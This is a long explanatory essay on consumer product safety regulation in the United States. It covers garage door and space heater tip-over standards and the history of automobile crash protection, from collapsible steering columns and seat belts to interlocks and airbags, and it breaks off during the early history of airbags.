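An automatic garage door can pin a child to the floor and keep pressing. The CPSC has attributed roughly 60 deaths of children aged 2 to 14 to these doors in the 15 years or so after March 1982. By 1982, the industry's voluntary standard, UL 325, called for a door to reverse within two seconds of hitting something. But older openers stayed in use, and a door that reverses only after hitting a child relies on a mechanism that may be out of adjustment.

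In November 1990, Congress made UL's requirements against entrapment binding on garage door openers manufactured from January 1991, without waiting for the CPSC to write a rule. It also required a second form of protection from January 1993, usually a light beam across the doorway that reverses the door if something blocks the beam. Later UL revisions become part of the federal rule unless the CPSC objects. Counting from 1982, the requirement for reversal on contact took about nine years, though reversing openers existed before then.

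When only a few people die each year, chance alone can double or halve the count, so it would take many years to show a decline. Openers also last a long time, and owners can knock the beam's sensors out of line. The main argument for the second safeguard is that it works before the door touches anyone.

### What the saw rule lacked

Cost explains part of the difference. The CPSC expected the mower standard to raise prices by 7% to 30%, while flesh detection could more than double the price of a cheap saw. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Lawn Mowers* puts the ongoing cost of testing, records and labels at only about $2.9 million a year, shared by some 34 suppliers.

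Makers of mowers, refrigerators, ovens and garage doors could also comply without a rival's permission. The Fifth Circuit could point to two ways of stopping a mower blade and to companies already selling one of them. But a table saw maker who wanted to comply had to license SawStop's patents or risk a lawsuit.

Who the victims were also mattered. A three-year-old trapped in a refrigerator or under a garage door has not accepted a risk in return for a lower price, so the argument from free choice hardly applies. It does apply to an adult who buys a mower or a saw, but a mower's blade brake interferes little with the work, while saw guards and false alarms interfere more. Drivers' irritation was enough to end the seat-belt interlock on cars.

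The law had also changed. Congress imposed the refrigerator and garage door safeguards, and the microwave standard was issued under a separate radiation law. The CPSC wrote the mower standard, but in 1979 a similar voluntary standard did not prevent it from issuing a federal one. The 1981 budget act that loosened the mower rule also required the agency to defer to a voluntary standard if it was adequate and widely followed. The CPSC's own injury data made it hard to show that the voluntary standard for saws did not meet that test.

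## Are obvious safeguards required early? Tip-over switches on space heaters

A tip-over switch cuts the power to a portable heater when the heater is no longer upright. It avoids most of the problems that held back flesh detection on saws, because it is a simple part, no single company controls it, and it hardly interferes with using the heater. Yet the main American safety standard for portable electric heaters did not require one until May 2025, and at least one certifier is giving makers until the end of 2028 to comply. Before the 2025 change, makers could protect against a fall in another way, which several officials seem not to have noticed.

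### How the switch works

One common type of tip-over switch uses a pendulum inside the heater. If the heater leans too far, the pendulum swings out of line and opens a pair of contacts, which cuts power to the heating elements. Inter Control, a component maker, sells one that opens at a tilt between 20 and 60 degrees.

The principle behind tip-over switches is about a century old. Egan (1928), in *Electric switch*, patented a gravity switch for electric irons. It is not clear when the first heater with a tip-over switch went on sale, but it was almost certainly before January 1987, when Arvin Industries applied for a patent on a light and buzzer so that owners would know why their heater had stopped. That patent, *Heater with alert indicator* (Townsend and White, 1988), described tip-over switches as already known in conventional radiant heaters.

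Cost may explain why some makers left the switch out. Marino, in *Portable electric heater deenergized by a tip-over responsive actuator*, a patent filed in 1992, called existing switches "relatively expensive" and proposed using the ordinary on-off lever instead. The lever stuck out of the front, so if the heater fell forward, the floor pushed it to "off". Marino gave no figures, and an inventor with a cheaper switch has a reason to exaggerate the price of existing ones. But CPSC's *Space Heaters Guidelines* (1998) put the price of a typical convection heater, which warms the air in a room, at $20 to $50, so even a small extra cost matters to a maker.

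### The terry cloth test

The voluntary standard for space heaters, UL 1278, did not require a tip-over switch, according to UL's newsletter article *Electric Heaters* (2009). Heaters certified to it had to pass a test in which an engineer tipped the heater onto terry cloth in the most dangerous position. A heater failed if it gave off embers, flame or molten metal, or if the cloth glowed or burned. The maker could pass with a tip-over switch or with a temperature-limiting control, which cuts the power when the heater gets too hot.

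There is a good case for this approach, which the law requires the CPSC to follow in its own rules. Some heaters have surfaces too cool to ignite cloth in any position, so a switch would add little to them. But a temperature control reacts only after a fallen heater has started to overheat, and the test uses one kind of cloth to represent everything that might be on a bedroom floor.

A switch can act before the heater lands. If a heater relied on a switch to pass, UL required the switch to work before the heater reached "critical balance", the smallest tilt from which it would fall under its own weight. For a simple upright heater,

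critical angle = arctan(b / h)

where b is the distance from the centre of the base to its edge and h is the height of the centre of gravity. A tower heater with a base 20 centimetres wide and a centre of gravity 30 centimetres up topples at about 18 degrees. A pendulum that opened only at 20 degrees would be too late. If the centre of gravity were half as high, the heater would not topple until about 34 degrees, and the same pendulum would work in time.

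### What officials thought the standard said

In 2004 the CPSC told the public that electric heaters were now required to have an automatic device that turns them off if they tip over. That statement is defensible if a temperature control counts as such a device, but few readers would have understood it that way. The CPSC was more careful in its 1998 guidelines for fire investigators, where it said that every heater made after 1991 should have an indicator light but told investigators to check whether a burned heater had a tip-over switch.

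The Senate Commerce Committee (2022) made a clearer mistake. Its chair, Maria Cantwell, and Richard Blumenthal, who chaired its consumer protection subcommittee, wrote to the CPSC that the UL standard required a tip-over switch. They complained that the standard was voluntary and asked the agency to consider a mandatory one if makers were not complying. But makers could still have left the switch out if the CPSC had made the existing text mandatory.

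Fire marshals seem to have made the same assumption in March 2025, two months before the standard changed. The Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office's *Consumer Alert* (2025) warned about an electric stove heater sold under the Mainstays brand. Investigators in Texas had found this model where three fatal fires began. The alert said the model did not comply with UL 1278 and had no tip-over switch. Under the text then in force, a missing switch was a failure only if the heater also failed the cloth test, and the alert gave no result for that test. Fire damage kept investigators from finding the exact cause of the fires, and they were still testing whether the heater's plastic legs could soften and let it fall.

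### The 2025 revision

Under the revised standard, "A moveable heater shall employ a tip-over switch." The switch must cut power to all the heating elements and keep it off until someone sets the heater upright, according to the *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2025) from Intertek, a company that tests and certifies products. Engineers must check this with the heater tipped over and in a separate inversion test, using different combinations of heating elements.

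The requirement has two exemptions:

- heaters that hang or mount on a wall or ceiling, and
- heaters rated at 208 volts or more.

Ordinary American wall sockets supply about 120 volts, so the rule covers nearly all the movable heaters that people plug in at home.

The cloth test still applies. If a heater needs its tip-over switch to pass that test, the switch must meet stricter requirements than one added only to satisfy the new clause. A maker whose heater already passes because of its temperature control can therefore probably add a simpler switch.

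Intertek will withdraw its certification of any heater that does not meet the revised standard by December 12, 2028. The adoption delay is then almost 42 years, counting from January 1987, when the switches were already known. That figure overstates how long people went without protection, because certified heaters had to pass the cloth test for at least part of that time. But the CPSC's 1998 guidelines gave portable heaters an average life of about eight years, so many heaters without a switch will probably still be in use in the mid-2030s.

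The text may change again. CPSC's *Arthur Lee, Engineering Sciences, will be participating in a virtual Technical Harmonization* (2026), a notice of an August meeting, shows that a joint US and Canadian standard for room heaters was still at the comment stage. Its drafters want to align it with international rules but keep national requirements that address particular safety concerns, and the tip-over switch could be one of those requirements.

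### Fires and deaths

Portable electric heaters were a major focus for the CPSC in the late 1980s, and new safety requirements in the voluntary standard took effect in 1991. The fire estimates show no clear benefit from these requirements.

| Period | What the figure covers | Fires a year | Deaths a year | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Portable electric heaters | 2,600 | 130 | 140 |
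| 1996 | Portable electric heaters | 2,500 | 130 | 200 |
| 2002–04 | All portable heaters | 2,400 | 100 | 230 |
| 2015–17 | All portable heaters | 1,700 | 80 | 150 |
| 2020–22 | All portable heaters | 1,600 | 70 | 150 |

The 1986 estimate comes from a CPSC safety warning, and the 1996 one from the agency's guidelines for investigators. If sales were steady and heaters lasted eight years, about 60% of those in use in 1996 were made after the 1991 requirements took effect. Estimated deaths were the same in 1996 as in 1986, and the agency saw no trend between 1992 and 1996. More households may have bought heaters in those years, which would hide some improvement.

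The estimate for 2020 to 2022, from CPSC's *Keep Warm and Safe This Winter* (2026), is not comparable with the first two, although it is much lower. It includes heaters that burn fuel, which should make it higher. But fire departments began using a new coding system in 1999, which lowered the figures for some products, partly because more fires were coded as "other". Chowdhury, Greene and Miller (2007) wrote in *2002–2004 Residential Fire Loss Estimates* that the CPSC's staff "strongly discourages" comparing estimates from before and after the change.

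Comparisons within the new system are more reliable, though not all fire departments used it until 2009. Between 2002–04 and 2020–22, portable heater fires fell by a third and deaths from them by 30%. The standard did not require a tip-over switch in any of those years, so such a requirement cannot have caused the decline. Makers may have fitted more switches anyway, and deaths in home fires of all kinds were also falling. *2015–2017 Residential Fire Loss Estimates* (Miller, 2020) reports that those deaths fell by about 13% between 2002–04 and 2015–17. Portable heater deaths fell by 20% over the same period.

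Federal agencies' estimates differ even for the same years. For 2017 to 2019, the CPSC estimated 1,700 portable heater fires and 70 deaths a year. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Portable Heater Fires in Residential Buildings (2017-2019)* (2021) estimated 1,100 fires and 65 deaths.

The Fire Administration also found that the leading factor, reported in 48% of these fires, was a heater too close to something that could burn. A few of those heaters may have fallen against a bed or curtain. But a tip-over switch does nothing about an upright heater with bedding pushed against it, which is how the CPSC described a fire that killed three children in Rome, New York, in the winter of 2003–04. The CPSC's estimates sort fires by the equipment, the heat source and the first thing to ignite, so they do not show how many started after a heater tipped over. If the new switches prevented a tenth of the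 deaths, or about seven a year, the drop would be too small to see in these figures, which went from 140 deaths in 2002 to 40 in 2003 and 130 in 2004.

### Twin Parks

On January 9, 2022, a fire in the Twin Parks North West tower in the Bronx killed 17 people, including eight children. PBS's *Safety doors failed in Bronx apartment fire that killed 17 people* reported that fire officials blamed a malfunctioning electric heater that had been running for a "prolonged period". The flames damaged only a small part of the 19-storey building. Most of the harm came from smoke, which spread because the apartment's front door and a door on the 15th floor failed to close automatically.

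The fire commissioner, Daniel Nigro, thought the blaze would probably have been contained if the apartment door had closed, according to Newsday. In late 2019, state inspectors had checked 14 apartments in the complex and found that the front doors of ten did not close by themselves (THE CITY, 2022). The owners said that in the July before the fire, maintenance staff had checked the door of the apartment where it started and found it working.

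The officials' accounts do not mention the heater falling over. Shahana Hanif, the city council member who sponsored the heater law that followed, told the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2022) that the heater had overheated and had no automatic shut-off. An overheating cut-off might have prevented the fire, but a tip-over switch might have made no difference. Another council member, Oswald Feliz, said that self-closing doors were the "one tool" that could have prevented the tragedy (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Signs Legislation Strengthening Fire Safety Enforcement and Education*, 2022).

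The city gave landlords less time to fix self-closing doors and raised the penalties for leaving them broken. From September 2022, New York City (2022) also banned the sale of electric space heaters unless they have a thermostat, a function that turns them off "upon overheating or tipping over", and a label from a recognised testing laboratory. The city therefore seems to have required a tip-over shut-off more than two years before UL did. The penalties for selling banned heaters are mild. A shop pays nothing for a first violation and at most $1,000 for a repeat within two years. The city counts violations by product line, so a hundred identical heaters on a shelf count as one violation.

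The state's law is looser. New York General Business Law's *Sale of electric space heaters* (2022), in force since April 2023, requires a thermostat, an "automatic shut-off" and certification by a federally recognised body. It does not mention tipping, so a heater that shuts off only when it overheats appears to comply.

### Heaters sold without certification

The New York laws changed nothing for some shops. In News 12's *Deadly Bronx fire spurs new legislation on space heaters*, the co-owner of a hardware store said that every heater the store had carried already shut off if it tipped over. Tip-over protection had therefore become fairly common without a law, at least among retailers that stocked only certified heaters.

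A voluntary standard has much less effect on a maker that never seeks certification. Intertek can withdraw a certificate, but a company selling uncertified heaters through an online marketplace doesn't have one. The 2028 deadline may give that company a slightly larger price advantage. The model fire code that UL discussed in 2009 calls for certified heaters, but inspectors seldom see what people plug in at home. A seller can also print a fake certification mark on the box. In their 2022 letter, the senators asked the CPSC how common certified heaters were, whether it had found counterfeits, and whether retail websites displayed safety information clearly.

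The first version of the state bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, explicitly included sales by distant sellers, because it covered heaters sold in the state "or to any person located in this state". The final law covers businesses that sell heaters in the normal course of business "in this state". A court might still apply that wording to a company that ships heaters to New York customers, but the law no longer covers those sales explicitly.

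A federal rule would cover heaters that are imported or sold online as well as those sold in shops. After the Bronx fire, Representatives Yvette Clarke and Ritchie Torres proposed one in the Safer Heat Act, which would have required an automatic shut-off and directed the CPSC to write a mandatory standard. Clarke objected that manufacturers could ignore the existing guidelines, BK Reader reported. The bill did not become law. The CPSC has instead relied on recalls, which happen only after people have taken the heaters home. Eight recalls between 2010 and the senators' letter covered about 925,000 heaters.

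The 2025 revision makes it harder for the CPSC to call UL 1278 inadequate and issue a mandatory standard on its own. The agency could instead try to show that too few makers follow UL 1278, but it would need an estimate of how many uncertified heaters are on sale, which the senators requested in 2022.

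## What forced crash protection into cars

Heater makers largely kept control of their own safety standard. American car makers asked Congress for much the same arrangement in 1966, but Congress refused and ordered the federal government to write safety standards for every new car. The first standards took effect on January 1, 1968. They covered seat belts and collapsible steering columns, which by the government's estimate have saved more lives than any other safety features in cars. Researchers, car makers and states contributed too. Researchers had worked out the principles of crash protection years earlier, and makers had begun to install some of the hardware before the rules required it. Most people didn't wear their seat belts until states began fining them in the 1980s.

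### The second collision

For decades, police, driving teachers and groups such as the National Safety Council blamed crashes on bad driving. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of the airbag written with support from an insurers' safety institute, describes the accepted view that the car was already as safe as its maker could make it. A few people disagreed early. In 1936, a conference appointed by President Roosevelt reported that engineering could protect drivers from their own folly better than the law could. The conference asked carmakers to act voluntarily, but they ignored it.

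Hugh DeHaven survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know how, so he studied people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded in 1942 that a body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across the body rather than along it. His research group at Cornell then helped the Indiana State Police collect crash data. DeHaven compared people in cars to fragile goods loose in a box, and the group's 1952 report linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown out of the car. Most of those who died inside had hit the doors, the steering assembly or the windshield.

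Two public health physicians, William Haddon and James Goddard, called the occupant's impact with the car the "second collision". They argued that the car seldom causes the crash, but that this second impact causes the injuries. They preferred "passive" protection, which works without any effort by the occupant, because public health agencies had found it more effective against other causes of death.

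The physics is simple. A car that hits a wall at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second, takes a moment to stop because its front end crumples. Its average deceleration is

a = v² / 2d

where v is the speed and d the stopping distance. If the front crumples by 60 centimetres, the car slows at about 15 times the force of gravity (15 g). A passenger without a belt keeps moving at 30 miles an hour and, with the dashboard half a metre away, reaches it when the car has almost stopped. If the dashboard gives by 5 centimetres, the passenger stops at about 180 g. DeHaven's falls suggested that people can survive such forces when they are spread over the body, but a knob or a steering hub concentrates them.

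### Belts and steering columns

A lap-and-shoulder belt holds a person to the car at the pelvis and chest, so they slow down with the car while its front end crumples. Engineers call this ride-down. The belt also keeps people from hitting the interior or flying out of the car. A lap belt alone lets the head and chest swing forward into the dashboard. Many newer belts have a pretensioner, which pulls in the slack at the start of a crash, and a load limiter, which lets out some webbing before the belt presses too hard on the ribs.

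The steering column needed a different solution. In cars built before the 1967 model year, it was a rigid pole ending in a narrow hub (Kahane, 1981, *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*). The driver hit the hub, and in some crashes the crumpling front end also pushed the pole back towards the driver.

The replacement steering column usually has two telescoping sections, each about eight inches long, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015). The section in the engine compartment collapses so that damage to the front of the car does not push the wheel backwards. The other collapses when the driver hits the wheel, while a device such as crushable mesh absorbs energy. In one federal test, a block shaped like a torso hits the steering assembly at 15 miles an hour, and the force on the block may not exceed 2,500 pounds. In another, a car hits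 a barrier at 30 miles an hour, and the column may move no more than five inches back into the cabin.

Kahane measured the effect by comparing 1966 cars, which had the old column, with 1968 cars, which had the new one. The 1968 cars in his data had more driver deaths in frontal crashes, but there were also more of them on the road. He therefore used passengers' deaths in frontal crashes as a yardstick, because the column does nothing for passengers. The 1966 cars had 2,119 driver deaths and 1,048 passenger deaths, and the 1968 cars had 2,573 and 1,463. The reduction for drivers is then

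1 − (2,573 / 1,463) / (2,119 / 1,048) = 13%

A second comparison, with drivers killed in side and rear crashes, gave 11.1%. Kahane settled on the average, 12.1%. The first figure may be too low because carmakers were also softening dashboards in those years, which protected the passengers.

### How Congress came to act

In 1956 Ford offered seat belts and padded dashboards as options and built its advertising around them. Buyers wanted more belts than Ford had planned for, but Chevrolet outsold Ford, and many in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell". Some Ford executives thought their sales would have been worse without the campaign. The slogan lasted, although one company's results in one year were too little evidence to support it.

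States applied the first effective pressure. In 1961, a New York law led the major carmakers to announce that anchorages for front lap belts would be standard on all their 1962 models. Soon afterwards they agreed to make the belts themselves standard from January 1964. One state could change cars across the country because carmakers did not want to build different versions for different states.

The federal government also used its position as a customer. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, spent years pushing for a law requiring safety features on cars that federal agencies bought, and Congress passed it in 1964. The General Services Administration, the agencies' purchasing arm, then listed 17 features for 1967 models. Senators pressed carmakers to offer these features to all buyers, and the list gave Congress a basis for the first national standards.

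Road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. At televised Senate hearings in July 1965, Robert Kennedy asked General Motors' leaders how much the company had spent on safety research the year before. They first said $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion, but the company later insisted the figure was $193 million. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had helped prepare the hearings, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* late that year. The book opened with an attack on General Motors' Corvair.

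General Motors hired private detectives to find out whether Nader had a financial stake in lawsuits over the Corvair. They also looked into his personal life, his politics and his attitude to Jews. The news broke in 1966 while Congress was considering a safety bill, and the company's president apologised to Nader at a Senate hearing. Carmakers had offered to write voluntary standards under an antitrust exemption, but they soon accepted federal ones. Both houses passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it on September 9.

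The scandal probably made the law stronger and quicker to pass, but Congress might well have acted without it. Johnson had already proposed a bill, and two powerful senators had promised to toughen it. In a Gallup poll in April 1965, 55% of Americans supported a law requiring seat belts in new cars and 15% opposed one.

Johnson's draft would have let the government set standards only if it found, after two years, that existing standards were inadequate. Congress removed that condition and required the government to set standards whether or not the industry had its own. Car regulators therefore avoided the test that later caused the CPSC so much trouble with table saws. Their standards still had to be practicable, and they had to be performance standards.

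### What the first standards changed

The new safety agency, now called NHTSA, proposed its steering column standards in December 1966 and finished them two months later. It moved fast because it borrowed from the government's purchasing rules and from engineering societies. Kahane reports that General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors had already put the new column in all their North American 1967 cars.

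The history of light trucks suggests that the makers did need a rule. The steering standards did not cover pickups and vans until September 1981. Volkswagen's van apparently had the new column by 1970 and General Motors' light trucks had it by 1973, but some makers waited until the deadline. Vans with nearly vertical columns posed an engineering problem. Even so, some light trucks got a proven safeguard more than a decade after every new car had it.

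NHTSA twice considered a crash test for the lower dashboard and never adopted one, but carmakers redesigned that area anyway. Front passengers' risk of death in frontal crashes fell by 20% between the 1964–66 models and the 1968–70 models, and Kahane thinks better dashboards were a large part of the reason. The threat of a rule may have been enough to prompt the redesign, as it perhaps was with riving knives on table saws.

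### Larsen v. General Motors

Meanwhile, courts were divided on whether a carmaker owed any duty to people hurt in a crash that its car had not caused. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Corvair in February 1964 when a head-on collision drove the steering column into his head. He said his injuries were more severe because the column moved back much further than those in cars designed to prevent this. He did not claim that the column caused the crash.

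General Motors answered that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy in a collision, because collisions were not part of a car's intended use. Another federal appeals court had accepted that argument in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966) and left the matter to legislators. Larsen's trial judge followed that ruling and dismissed his case.

In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit revived the lawsuit. It held that carmakers must take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of injury in a collision, since collisions are a foreseeable part of driving. It did not decide whether the Corvair's steering column was defective.

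Later judges limited the duty. The judges in *Dreisonstok* (489 F.2d 1066), the Volkswagen microbus case that Ryobi cited decades later, pointed out that drivers had found "just about every conceivable way of wrecking an automobile". If a maker were liable whenever it could foresee a crash, it would have to build a crash-proof car. The judges therefore asked whether the risk of injury was unreasonable. Makers also owe damages only for the extra harm the design caused, so the injured person has to show what a better design would have prevented.

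*Larsen* was decided ten weeks after the federal steering standards took effect, so it cannot have prompted them. It mattered for parts of the car the standards did not cover, because injured people could now sue over any part that made their injuries worse.

### Counting the lives saved

Kahane estimates in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that safety features in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715, steering assemblies for 79,989 and frontal airbags for 42,856.

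Nobody can count deaths that did not happen, so the model works backwards from those that did. Suppose 381 belted drivers die in head-on and similar crashes between vehicles, in cars that also have an airbag and a collapsible column. NHTSA's earlier studies found that in such crashes the column cuts deaths by 12.1%, the belt cuts the remainder by 42%, and the airbag cuts what is left by 25.3%. Without all three, the number of deaths would have been

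381 / (0.879 × 0.58 × 0.747) = 1,000

The three features therefore saved 619 lives. The model removes the newest feature first, which credits 129 lives to the airbag, 369 to the belt and 121 to the column. A different order would divide the 619 differently. Kahane calls it "a leap of faith" to assume that these survivors exist when nobody can identify them.

The total includes lives saved by features that makers installed early or were never required to install, so it doesn't measure the effect of regulation alone. It also depends heavily on whether people wore their belts. The biggest jump, from 4,835 lives saved in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, came when states began requiring people to buckle up, about twenty years after front lap belts became standard equipment.

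In *U.S. Auto Safety Has Progressed Considerably in 20 Years* (1985), Nader credited federal efforts with saving over 100,000 lives, citing the Department of Transportation. Kahane's yearly figures add up to only about 55,000 through 1984. The department may have counted lives saved by federal highway and driver programmes, which Kahane leaves out.

His figures also show that deaths of car and light truck occupants per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles and greater belt use cut the risk by 56%, and everything else, including better roads, better medicine and an older driving population, cut it by 57%. These reductions multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43, or 19%, of the original risk. But by 1975 vehicle safety had reduced the risk by less than 10%, so Nader's case for the standards is much weaker for the early years than for the period after 1984.

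### Do drivers use up the gains?

The model assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, challenged that assumption in 1975. He argued that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to drive slowly, so they will drive faster. A safeguard that cuts deaths per crash by 20% does not reduce total deaths if the number of crashes rises by 25%. NHTSA's effectiveness studies mostly compare what happens to different people once a crash occurs, so they could easily miss such a rise.

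Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the 1966 regulations and concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He estimated that the rules had made crashes less harmful but more frequent.

Critics soon attacked Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations and found them unstable. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, accounted for motorcycles separately, removed some doubtful stand-ins for driver behaviour and found that regulation had reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains seemed to "swamp" it. Graham later estimated the benefits of flesh detection on table saws.

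Belt laws allow a better test, because states passed them at different times. If belted drivers take more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts don't protect, should die. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant sign of this, and found that belts reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had estimated. That gap could have another cause, such as the riskiest drivers being the last to buckle up.

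Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Most versions of the analysis showed no increase in deaths outside the car. A few showed one, mainly when the researchers gave populous states more weight, so additional deaths outside the car may have offset some of the benefit.

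Peltzman's best support comes from Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that cautious people were more likely to buy cars with airbags and antilock brakes. After allowing for that, they found that neither feature significantly reduced collisions or injuries. But airbags aren't meant to prevent collisions, and the sample contained only 32 crashes with a possible or evident injury, too few to rule out a substantial benefit.

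*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers from 1963 to 1973 fully offset the benefits of safety measures by driving more dangerously. Racing drivers win by using added safety to go faster, so this is weak evidence about commuters.

Some people probably drive a little less carefully in safer cars, but the belt-law studies are hard to reconcile with Peltzman's claim that this cancelled the benefit. It is especially unlikely for steering columns, since few drivers know what kind they have. Peltzman never advised anyone to leave a belt off, and in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong) he called his paper "a primitive piece of work" while still defending the theory.

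### Ratings and stability control

In 1966 a Senate committee thought buyers could not judge which cars were safer. Since 1979 NHTSA has published crash-test results for new models through its New Car Assessment Program, so that makers can compete on safety above the legal minimum. Kahane credits improvements linked to the ratings with saving belted car occupants, but NHTSA found no such effect in light trucks. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* attributes the progress to both "regulatory push" and "demand pull". Global NCAP promotes crash-test ratings, so it has an interest in crediting demand pull.

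Electronic stability control is the best case for the combination. Sensors compare the driver's steering with how the car is actually turning. If the car begins to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line, without any action by the driver. The system was easier to add because it shares many parts with antilock brakes.

Mercedes-Benz first sold electronic stability control in 1997. From 2001, NHTSA's buying guides told the public which models had it. Crash data soon showed that fatal crashes that began with a rollover fell by 60% for cars and 74% for light trucks between the last three model years without the system and the first three with it. But only 7.4% of vehicles sold in the 2003 model year had it.

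NHTSA issued a rule in April 2007 that required stability control on 55% of 2009 models and on all new cars and light trucks by 2012. In the 2007 model year, more than half of new light trucks already had it, but fewer than a quarter of cars did.

Carmakers stayed ahead of the rule's schedule, and the full change to stability control took about fifteen years from the first sale. Most early buyers chose sport utility vehicles or expensive cars. Stability control became standard on most pickups and inexpensive cars only in the 2010 or 2011 model year, when the rule already required it on at least three-quarters of new vehicles.

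## What happens when makers and drivers resist: seat-belt interlocks and airbags

Unlike stability control, the seat-belt interlock drew objections from many drivers. It kept new 1974 cars from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Congress banned the requirement little more than a year after those cars went on sale. Airbags were also hard to introduce, even though they need no action from the driver. Car makers fought an airbag rule for most of two decades, and when airbags became common, the early ones killed more than a hundred children.

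### The car that would not start

A sensor in each front seat detected weight, and a switch in the belt detected whether it was fastened. The starter worked only if the person sat down before buckling, so owners couldn't defeat the system by leaving the belt fastened behind them. A dog or a heavy bag on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting.

The federal government allowed the interlock as a way to delay airbags. NHTSA had ordered makers to give front-seat occupants passive protection by August 1973, which in practice meant airbags. In April 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford Motor Company complained to President Nixon about the cost. According to Albaum, Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to have the airbag rule stopped. In October 1971, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to August 1975 and letting makers install belts with an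 interlock in the meantime. Ford Motor Company had promoted the idea, though Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House suggested it. NHTSA had no research on whether an interlock would work.

The interlock raised belt use, at least at first. A buzzer and warning light, required since January 1972, had made no measurable difference. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, observed drivers in cities, 44% of those in cars with the interlock wore both the lap and the shoulder belt, against 8% in cars with only the buzzer and light. Surveys by General Motors and Ford found even higher use. But these figures all came from the first months, before many owners had disconnected the device, often with a mechanic's help.

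By mid-October 1973 NHTSA had received over 400 letters about the interlock, about 98% of them hostile. Newspapers ran stories of drivers stranded by faulty interlocks. People who write to regulators are not typical, and in the insurers' survey only about 29% of owners named the interlock among the features they liked least. But Congress gave the complaints more weight. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to forbid the requirement, the Senate backed a similar measure by 64 to 21 in September, and President Ford signed the ban on October 28.

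The law also barred NHTSA from requiring a continuous buzzer. More importantly for airbags, it gave Congress 60 days to veto any future rule requiring protection other than belts.

### Why appliance interlocks survived

A microwave oven's door interlock adds no extra step, because a cook has to close the door anyway to keep the food and steam inside. The seat-belt interlock made people buckle up every time they started the car, although most of them had chosen not to wear belts. A fault was also more serious than in a microwave, because it could leave someone stuck in a car park at night.

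Timing also made interlocks easier to accept on microwaves than in cars. Hardly any households owned a microwave when the federal standard took effect, so few people remembered one without interlocks, whereas buyers of 1974 cars were used to cars that started without a buckled belt. Members of Congress could also argue more easily for freedom of choice on seat belts, because an unbelted driver mostly endangers himself, while a leaking oven can injure anyone in the kitchen.

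Almost no one with influence supported the interlock, either. General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat had asked NHTSA to drop it because they expected breakdowns and angry customers. Safety campaigners wanted airbags instead. John Moss, the congressman who led the opposition to the House ban, told colleagues that the interlock came from White House interference, and he put most of his effort into saving the passive protection rule.

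Dislike of compulsion can't fully explain why the interlock failed, because most of the belt-use laws that states passed a decade later lasted. By then more people accepted belts, and the laws imposed fines rather than keeping cars from starting.

### How an airbag works

An airbag has to detect a crash and inflate before the person hits the steering wheel or dashboard. Ford's engineers identified both problems in 1957 and estimated that an airbag would have about 40 milliseconds.

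1. A sensor measures how sharply the car is slowing. One early design held a steel ball in a tube with a magnet, and a hard enough crash pulled the ball free and closed an electrical contact. Newer cars use accelerometer chips and a processor that distinguishes a crash from a pothole.
2. The sensor circuit fires an igniter in the inflator, which sets off a solid chemical. For years this was usually sodium azide, which breaks down into sodium and nitrogen gas: 2NaN₃ → 2Na + 3N₂. Other ingredients turn the sodium into something less dangerous.
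3. The gas fills the folded bag, which bursts through its cover.
4. The person sinks into the bag and pushes gas out through vents, so the bag absorbs the impact instead of bouncing them back.

In the 30-mile-an-hour crash described earlier, the car slows at about 15 g, or roughly 150 metres per second squared. An unbelted person gains on the car by

d = ½at²

where a is the car's deceleration and t the time since the crash began. That comes to 3 centimetres after 20 milliseconds and 12 centimetres after 40. If the sensor takes the first 20 milliseconds, the bag has about 20 left to fill.

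This speed also makes an airbag dangerous. A bag that expands 30 centimetres in 20 milliseconds moves at an average of 15 metres a second, or 34 miles an hour. Someone sitting well back meets the bag once it is full, but a child leaning on the dashboard or a short driver close to the wheel can be hit while it is still expanding.

### Patents, fleets and delays

John Hetrick applied for a patent on an inflatable cushion for cars in August 1952 and received it a year later. Serious development began around 1964, and the parts supplier Eaton, Yale & Towne soon took the lead. In 1967 researchers reported that baboons behind pre-inflated airbags had survived impacts of up to 57 g without gross injury, while baboons in a harness died at 40 g.

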